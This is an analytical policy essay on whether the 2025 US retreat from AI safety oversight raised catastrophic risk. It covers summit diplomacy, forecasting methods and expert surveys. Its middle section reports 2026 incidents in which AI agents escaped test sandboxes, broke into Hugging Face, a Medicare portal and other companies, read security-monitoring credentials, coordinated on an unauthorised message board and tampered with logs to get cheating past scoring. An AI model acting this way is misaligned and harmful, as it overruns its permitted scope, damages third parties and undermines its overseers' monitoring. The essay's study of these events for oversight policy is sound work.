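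A hotline is useful only if the government at one end knows that something has gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. The US has no federal rule requiring such reports. The 2023 order did not require them either, so the 2025 turn didn't remove an existing requirement, but the administration had not added one by late 2026.

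### Did Paris break the momentum toward thresholds?

| | Before Paris | At Paris | After Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | Two: one by three institutes including the US, one by nine members without it | None | One, by the same nine members |
| Commitments with measurable content | Governments to propose risk thresholds, and 16 companies to publish safety frameworks, by the Paris summit | None on catastrophic risk | None in the New Delhi declaration; a US–China exchange due by November 2026 |
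| Participating states | Bletchley: 28 and the EU; Seoul ministers: 27 and the EU | 57, including China but not the US or UK | New Delhi: 89 and the EU, including the US, UK and China |

The number of signatories rose while the commitments became weaker. Getting 89 countries to sign a text is easier when it requires almost nothing of them, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of coordination.

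The case against the Paris summit is that governments missed their deadline for agreeing on shared thresholds there and did not set a new one. The thresholds would have given them a common standard for when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Without them, developers went on setting their own, and American officials had no agreed standard to apply when they restricted Fable. Summit deadlines can work, since many companies published their safety frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. After the United States, home to the leading developers, dismissed AI safety from the stage, other governments had less reason to try again.

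Those who think the summit changed little reply that there was little momentum to lose. Ministers had stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals, and nobody faced a penalty for missing the date. Countries could even largely interpret the purpose of the safety institutes for themselves, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. The shift in emphasis had also begun before Paris. In May 2024, eight months before Trump took office, leaders in Seoul put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as goals and were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". In Paris, President Macron and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also promised to cut red tape.

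The timing supports this reply. The Paris summit opened 264 days after the ministers' statement, and Biden was president for the first 243 of those days. If governments had no serious proposals by then, the effort had largely failed before Vance spoke. Trump's election in November 2024 could have discouraged work in the last three months, but little seems to have emerged in public in the more than five months before it.

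The continuing technical work is a weaker defence. Better test methods make thresholds possible, but testers can't decide how much risk a society should accept. Ministers had set out to prepare that political decision. The nine other members also couldn't easily replace the United States, because most leading developers are American.

### Telling a cause from a symptom

Drafts of the Paris statement and of any threshold proposals would be the most useful evidence. If officials had written thresholds into a draft in late 2024 and removed them after the new US administration objected, the turn toward opportunity caused their loss. If the drafts never contained thresholds, France's agenda or a general lack of interest is the better explanation.

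Knowing when the US withdrew from the second joint test, if it ever joined, would help in the same way. A decision before 20 January 2025 would point to staffing or priorities under Biden, and a later one to the turn. British records could show whether ministers had decided against the statement before they learned the American position. When reporters asked whether Britain was following Washington, a spokesman for the prime minister said he was not aware of the American reasons, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*.

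The later American decisions are easier to attribute to the turn toward AI opportunity than to the summit. The administration could have declined to back the 2026 safety report even if Vance had not gone to Paris, and it agreed to talk to China about dangerous AI despite having refused to sign the summit declaration. These choices suggest that the administration's priorities and the incidents of summer 2026 mattered more than the summit did.

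## Would the earlier policy have prevented the AI incidents of 2026?

The 2023 order would probably not have prevented any of the main AI incidents of 2026, because it required developers to report on their models but not to test them securely. A stronger law could have prevented some incidents and revealed others sooner, but only if it had covered what developers do with models before release. In each incident, AI agents that a developer or its contractor was running internally broke into someone else's computer systems.

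### How agents broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolated test environment and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. Greenblatt investigated for the safety research group Redwood Research, alongside METR. His *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board.

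The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. But in late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

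OpenAI found several causes. Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and the agents rarely gave up when a task looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also run the test without the monitoring and safeguards it used elsewhere.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude broke into real organisations during hacking exercises. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

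Irregular, an Israeli start-up, built all four tests. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first considered this mainly an operational failure, but later concluded that Claude had also tended to dismiss evidence that its targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests that Irregular ran. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but confirmed the incidents publicly only after the Wall Street Journal reported them in September. Google argued that the model had stopped each time and done no damage. Meta disclosed a similar case over the summer. According to ETV Bharat's *Google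 Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

The Australian incident began during a research task, not a hacking test. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its request for some information. The agent broke in and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

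| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Public, 21 July |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | Victims, from 27 July; public, 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Public, by mid-September |
| Google, three companies | May | End of July | Public, 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Agency, 10 September; public, later that month |

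Most of these delays came before the developer knew what had happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach and then at least 29 more to report it. Anthropic took about three months to find its April case but only six days to publish it. Unlike the other victims, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and it announced it on 16 July.

### What the 2023 order would have changed

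The government already knew about many of these models. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI throughout, and Google signed one in May. Neither agreement prevented a break-in, so more information about the models probably would not have either.

The main exception is the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never planned to release this model, so an agreement to test models before release could easily miss it. The 2023 order applied to training, so it would have covered the model if its training exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It likely did, since OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its flagship models.

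Even so, the reports would have come at the wrong time. Under the quarterly system that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, OpenAI would have had to tell it by 15 April 2026 about training planned up to October. If the Bureau had sent its detailed questions that day, the answers would have been due on 15 May. That was three days after an agent first left a message for other agents and 11 days before one first reached the internet without permission. The next notification was due on 15 July, four days after the break-in at Hugging Face began.

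The order would not have required better containment either. Its security questions covered the theft of models, not attacks by them, and it set no standard for contractors such as Irregular.

The earlier policy would not have sped up disclosure either, because it did not require companies to report incidents. Even if the Bureau had asked about incidents in its quarterly questions, each developer's next notification after discovery would have been due on 15 October, later than every disclosure in the table. The order also did not require companies to warn victims or foreign governments.

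### What a stronger law could have changed

The Trump administration's own discussions give some idea of what stronger law might have followed the 2023 order, though it is hard to know. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that early drafts of the June 2026 order would have required companies to share models before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped draft plans for an independent regulator, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to vet models.

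Compulsory sharing before release would have done little to prevent these incidents, which happened while developers were still testing their models or using them internally. It might even have caused more, since every extra test of a model's hacking skill is another chance for an accident. Government tests carry this risk too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that UK AISI reported an incident from its own testing on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

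A rule on secure testing would have helped more, especially with the tests Irregular ran. The open connection was an ordinary set-up error, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal it. Such errors happen under any government, but Irregular worked for several developers, so one competent inspection early in the year might have prevented the break-ins by both Claude and Gemini.

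An inspection would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A duty to monitor internal tests would have been more likely to prevent it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved some of its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

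The law would also have needed to specify when a company must stop a test, because staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A government could have required this earlier.

The agent in the Medicare portal breach was doing research on the internet, so isolation was not the issue. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A law requiring similar safeguards for internal agents with internet access might have prevented the breach.

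### Would a reporting deadline have helped?

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. If a federal law had set the same deadline and covered break-ins of this kind, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days before it did. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that OpenAI should have given notice earlier, even with partial information.

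The Australian government caused some of the delay. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days later. A legal duty to report would have helped only if the recipient had been ready to act.

The deadline would have changed less in the other cases. Google would have had to tell officials by early August, but not necessarily the public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google notified authorities but doesn't give a date. Anthropic began telling victims three days after it found the first three cases, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it.

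A rule that covered near misses could have made a bigger difference at Hugging Face. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July because the agents' activity had made an internal service fail. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it to officials by 8 July, three days before the break-in. But officials would have had to understand the danger faster than the people leading OpenAI's response, who did not yet know how much the agents were communicating. A report on what the other OpenAI team saw in late May would have given officials about six weeks' notice.

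A deadline also doesn't help with an incident nobody has found. Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and Representative Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic that nothing suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. A duty to review test records promptly might have exposed the January case within weeks, and Irregular could then have closed the connection before the break-ins in April and May. This is the best argument that a stronger law would have prevented some of the year's incidents.

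It is much less certain that Congress would have passed such a law. Even California, which went further than Washington, requires a report on a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Suppose a stronger federal law had a one-in-four chance of passing by 2026, an even chance of covering internal testing, and an even chance of stopping a particular incident. The chance of preventing that incident would then be 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, but each of the three conditions is uncertain, so the turn is probably only slightly to blame for any one break-in.

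### Are the incidents evidence about catastrophe?

The number of incidents is weak evidence about whether the turn made a catastrophe more likely, because models became much better at hacking between 2024 and 2026 and developers gave them more and longer tests. In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran ten times as many tests would expect ten times as many break-ins, regardless of who was president.

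The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look and what they choose to publish. Anthropic found its fourth case in records that its first search had missed. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. By the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. A government that forced companies to search and report would have recorded more incidents in 2026, even if it had made the tests safer.

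Small incidents do not necessarily grow into catastrophes. The reported harm was mainly stolen credentials, exposed data and some deleted records. By contrast, a survey of experts reported by Semafor defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harm to civilisation as a whole. The agents were mostly trying to finish tasks people had given them, and most of those tasks involved hacking. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals of its own or tried to hide what it did.

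The Hugging Face case is less reassuring. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, apparently to get their cheating past the scoring system. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, but others continued after expressing doubts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said models had become capable enough for a real loss of control.

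People who hold the higher-risk view can therefore argue that the small amount of damage is irrelevant. OpenAI's staff missed warnings for weeks, several victims noticed nothing, and outsiders learned what had happened mostly because companies chose to tell them. A more dangerous model could exploit the same gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the Medicare breach was not among the first six reports OpenAI published under a voluntary disclosure policy on 16 September. The policy set a slower process for cases that affected outsiders.

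Outside investigators also depended on the companies. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), although the agents had begun using a message board in May. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff. Anthropic later agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks, but no federal rule required it to.

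This argument makes a persuasive case for oversight but a weaker one about the effect of the 2025 turn, because the 2023 order had not provided that oversight. Revoking the order removed one possible starting point for a law to provide it, and the administration's opposition to binding rules made such a law less likely before the agents reached Hugging Face.

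## What evidence could tell the competing views apart?

Records of why a company shortened a test, or of when officials first learned of a model, would distinguish the higher-risk view from the little-change view much better than incidents like those of 2026 can, but most such records are confidential. The main expert surveys can't substitute for them because none compared the risk with and without the turn toward AI opportunity.

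### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Heuer (1999) made this point to analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. Heuer thought analysts tend to pick a favourite explanation and collect facts that fit it, without noticing that most of those facts fit other explanations too. He advised them to take one fact at a time and ask how probable it would be under each explanation.

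Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into a change of belief:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the higher-risk view is right) ÷ P(evidence if the little-change view is right)

The probabilities in the next few paragraphs are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts by giving each view a 50% chance, and the chance of a serious AI incident in a given year is 0.9 if the higher-risk view is right and 0.8 if the little-change view is right. If an incident happens, the odds become 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 to 1, so the probability of the higher-risk view rises only to 1.125 ÷ 2.125, or 53%. Suppose instead that someone finds an internal document showing that a company cut its tests because federal reporting had ended. If the chance of finding such a document is 0.2 under the higher-risk view and 0.02 under the little-change view, the odds become 10 to 1 and the probability rises to 91%.

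A year with no incident would also be evidence. It would lower the probability of the higher-risk view to 33%, because such a year is twice as likely under the little-change view (0.2 against 0.1). A search that failed to find the document would lower it only to 45%. On average, the search would change the probability by 9 percentage points, up or down, and waiting a year for an incident would change it by 5. The search is therefore about twice as informative as the wait, rather than ten times, because it would usually find nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has experimented with ranking questions about AI similarly, by the value of the information their answers would provide.

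Weak pieces of evidence can add up only if they are independent. Six independent incidents, each with the same probabilities as before, would bring the probability of the higher-risk view to 67%. The break-ins by Claude and Gemini count as little more than one piece of evidence, because Irregular ran all the tests in which they occurred.

Strong evidence needs the most careful checking, because the conclusion depends on it. The closest public equivalent to the imagined document is Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge to pause, and Anthropic may have overstated the part that politics played. If the chance of finding such a document under the little-change view were 0.1 instead of 0.02, finding it would raise the probability of the higher-risk view to only 67%.

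### Ten indicators

| Indicator | If the turn raised risk | If it changed little | Data source | Delay | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time before release | Falls faster after the turn, most where no outside rule applies | Keeps to its earlier trend | Company logs, testers' contracts | Months | Automated tests and more frequent releases |
| Outside access to unreleased models | Shrinks or comes with more conditions | Stays the same or grows | Model cards, evaluators' reports | Weeks after a release | Companies open up after embarrassing incidents |
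| Government knowledge of models in training | Officials learn late or from the press | Officials learn as early by agreement | Commerce Department and CAISI records | Years, since much is secret | Some companies volunteer more than others |
| Evaluator staffing | Experienced testers leave and posts stay empty | Turnover matches other technical agencies | Federal personnel data | Up to a year | General federal cuts, higher private pay |
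| American lead over China | Shrinks as permitted chips arrive | Changes regardless of export decisions | CAISI, Epoch AI | Months | Smuggled and rented chips |
| Open-weight lag | Shrinks because of releases that Washington encouraged | Depends on Chinese releases | UK AISI, Epoch AI | Months | Models tuned to well-known benchmarks |
| Disclosure delay | Grows because companies expect no federal penalty | Depends on how fast companies find incidents | Incident timelines, state summaries | Months | Nobody can count undiscovered incidents |
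| Response time in a crisis | Agencies act more slowly than in comparable earlier cases | Agencies act about as fast | Reviews after a crisis, exercises | Until the next crisis or exercise | No two crises are alike |
| Reasons for cutting a test | Internal papers cite the end of federal oversight | They cite rivals, cost or better methods | Court cases, subpoenas, whistleblowers | Years | Staff may blame politics |
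| Releases changed after a government test | Become rarer, though models are more dangerous | Stay as common | CAISI and company records | Years | Developers may fix more problems themselves |

Government knowledge of models in training is probably the most useful of these, because the revocation ended the requirement meant to provide it. A congressional committee with access to both sets of records could compare the date each large training run began with the date officials learned of it. Testing time is less useful on its own, since competition also shortens tests. The open-weight lag is even less useful as long as Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models.

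Each indicator measures a different point between a policy and a catastrophe. Staffing changes soon after a policy changes, so the two are fairly easy to link, but an agency can lose testers without anyone being harmed. Deaths and losses measure harm directly but come late and have many causes. The economist Alberto Abadie (2021) suggests using leading indicators when a policy's effects take a long time to appear, but for AI policy the links between those indicators and catastrophe are disputed.

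Even good near-term evidence may not change many minds about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people concerned about AI and sceptics disagreed by roughly 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe. The answer to one of the best short-term questions the researchers found would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point. A narrower question than how dangerous AI is, such as whether a particular company cut its tests because of federal policy, should be easier to settle.

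People also need to agree in advance on what would count as evidence. A question on the play-money market Manifold, *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety*, ended with the answer "no", but traders argued over whether renaming the institute amounted to closing it. In June 2026, a directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did not count this as a government restriction on a release, because the model was already public.

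### One event and no untreated country

Economists often estimate a policy's effect by comparing places that adopted it with places that didn't. When only one place adopted it, they can compare that place with a weighted average of others, a method called synthetic control. Abadie illustrates it with German reunification. A weighted average of other rich countries closely follows West Germany's income per head until 1990, and the gap afterwards is the estimated effect of reunification.

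Synthetic control is poorly suited to the United States in 2025. Most leading developers are American, so no mixture of other countries resembles the United States, and Abadie advises against using the method in such cases. The UK and the EU also changed course, and developers elsewhere react to what American companies do. If reunification also hurt Austria, one of the countries in the average, the method would understate the damage to West Germany. Similarly, if American policy led a European developer to loosen its tests, comparing American developers with that developer would understate the turn's effect.

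The record before the turn is also short. Abadie's West German data begin in 1960, 30 years before reunification, while Anthropic published the first safety framework only 16 months before Trump revoked the 2023 order. Other shocks came at about the same time as the turn. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, the administration cut staff across the federal government, and new European duties began in August 2025. Any of these could have changed several of the ten indicators.

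People also expected the turn before it happened. In January 2024, Metaculus, a public forecasting site, opened a question on whether Biden's order would last until November 2028, *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024). Improve the News' *Will Trump rescind Biden's AI safety order* dates the Republican promise to repeal the order to 8 July 2024, and quotes Samuel Hammond, three days after the election, predicting a "day one repeal". The next day Kalshi opened a betting market, *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024).

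If people may have reacted early, Abadie recommends moving the start date back to before any such reaction was possible. With a July 2024 start date, Anthropic's loosening of its policy that October would move out of the baseline and become a possible early effect of the turn. OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to dissolve its team on controlling highly capable AI would remain in the baseline.

The partial return to oversight in 2026 makes the effect of the 2025 turn even harder to isolate, because safety test results from late 2026 could reflect both that turn and the June 2026 order. But forecasters did not treat the order as a full reversal. In July, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance of a qualifying law or order by the end of the year.

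### Comparisons that could still help

Comparing what one company does in Europe and the United States avoids some of these problems. Developers that signed the European code must send the European Commission a safety report before launch, but no rule requires them to give one to CAISI. If a company gave the Commission test results that it withheld from CAISI, the legal duty would be a likely reason. That would help show how useful the American reporting duty might have been, though not whether officials would have used the reports.

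Researchers could also compare one company's tests for different dangers. The June 2026 order covered hacking but not biological weapons. If federal attention affects how carefully companies test, the time they spend on hacking tests should have risen after June relative to biology tests. But Mythos and the summer's break-ins also gave companies reasons to test for hacking more carefully.

A third comparison is between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing before the revocation, while Google, Microsoft and xAI had not. If federal scrutiny mattered, the second group should have cut testing more after the revocation. Suppose the first group cut its average testing time from eight weeks to six, and the second from eight to four. The second group's extra two-week cut would estimate the effect of losing that scrutiny. But with only five companies, one unusual company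 could produce the whole difference. Abadie recommends leaving out each member of a comparison group in turn to see whether the result holds.

State laws are of limited use for this purpose because the same few companies must obey the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the laws' start dates differ, so researchers can check whether companies report incidents faster after New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect in January 2027, and whether they test more thoroughly once Illinois requires audits in 2028. Court cases could end this opportunity early. According to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, the Justice Department set up its task force against state AI laws in January 2026.

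These comparisons would measure the turn's effect on particular practices. Estimating its effect on catastrophic risk also requires a judgement about how much those practices affect that risk, and people usually ask experts for that judgement.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of experts on AI catastrophe. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic.

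Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The experts on average gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on with their existing practices. If organisations and governments instead made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the experts put five above 10%.

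| Risk | Existing practices continue | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These percentages depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Other thresholds are far lower. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which it says is consistent with California's SB 53. The financial threshold in the Delphi survey may also be easier to reach than the one for deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to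 rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid.

It would also be wrong to add the 18 risks together, because many of them overlap. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the others happened only when the most likely one did, it would be 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring one.

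The survey doesn't isolate the effect of the turn. It began eight months after the revocation, so its description of existing practices already included the turn, and nobody asked the experts what they would have expected if the 2023 order had continued. An expert could give the same high figures whether they thought the turn had doubled the danger or made no difference.

The gap between the two scenarios doesn't measure the turn's effect either, because the 2023 order was not a full programme of pragmatic mitigation and each expert may have imagined a different programme. If, for illustration, keeping Biden's policy would have delivered a tenth of the benefit the experts had in mind, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would have been about one percentage point lower (0.1 × 9.5). But the survey gives no reason to choose a tenth over a hundredth or a half.

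The experts may also be too pessimistic. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer such surveys, and forecasting research has often found that subject experts give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records do. A steady bias would matter less if researchers asked the same people the same questions each year, and Saeri and colleagues recommend repeated surveys. There is no matching survey from 2024 to compare these figures with.

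### Forecasts that depend on policy

Some forecasters have estimated risk with and without a policy, which comes closer to the question of whether the turn changed the risk. One early attempt came five months before Biden signed the 2023 order. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports on a two-day workshop with around 20 participants. They put the chance of AI agents repeatedly improving their own software at 90% without restrictions on how such agents use AI models, and at 67% with them. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the restrictions would have been much stricter than anything in the 2023 order.

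Workshop participants thought meaningful federal action before 2027 was unlikely. This supports the little-change view, because it suggests that strong rules were unlikely even before the turn. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) still found a low perceived likelihood of comprehensive federal measures in the next five to ten years. But forecasters can miss sudden policy changes in either direction. The workshop participants also gave mandatory reporting of large training runs only a 15% chance by 2026, and Biden ordered it within months.

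Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* compares policies more directly. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also had to keep their models' weights closed and guard against users who try to bypass safeguards, and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

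The experts therefore expected these policies to remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 ÷ 0.95). But the 2023 order did not require closed weights, so revoking it did not remove this protection. The experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

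Experts in the institute's 2026 survey gave forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress, not on policy. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress by 2030 was rapid, and a 2% chance if it was slow. If the turn made rapid progress five percentage points more likely and slow progress five points less likely, these figures would imply that it raised the risk by 0.4 points (0.05 × 8). The five-point shift is invented, and the calculation assumes that speed itself causes the difference in risk.

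Other forecasts covered the turn itself but not its effect on catastrophic risk. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* recorded a 29% chance that reporting requirements would still be in place at the end of 2025. By November 2025, Metaculus (2025) had two versions of the question, at 5% and 15%.

Even a forecast of catastrophe under each policy could mislead. Dynomight explains in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that such forecasts show which events tend to occur together, but not which causes which. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same point with the 2016 presidential election. This is a problem for AI because danger can lead to regulation. The 2023 workshop's forecast was a 30% chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise.

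Suppose AI is dangerous in half of all futures and fairly safe in the rest. Governments adopt strict rules in 30% of the dangerous futures and 10% of the safe ones. The rules cut the chance of catastrophe by a quarter, from 4% to 3% in dangerous futures and from 0.4% to 0.3% in safe ones. Three-quarters of the futures with strict rules are dangerous, so the average risk with rules is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 0.3%, or about 2.3%. Only about 44% of the futures without rules are dangerous, so the average risk without them is about 2.0%. A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore report a higher risk with the rules than without them, even though the rules reduce the risk in both kinds of future.

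A better question would separate the policy's effects from the events that lead to it. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) wants each forecast to specify the condition, the outcome, the deadline, the place and the part AI must play in causing the harm. One of his examples is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. Researchers could ask forecasters for the chance of that outcome with and without the 2023 reporting duty, supposing that a coin toss decides whether the duty returns, so that they don't treat its return as a sign that something has already gone wrong. Forecasters would also need to know who would read the reports and what officials could do in response, because Abaluck expects such forecasts to depend heavily on the details of the policy.
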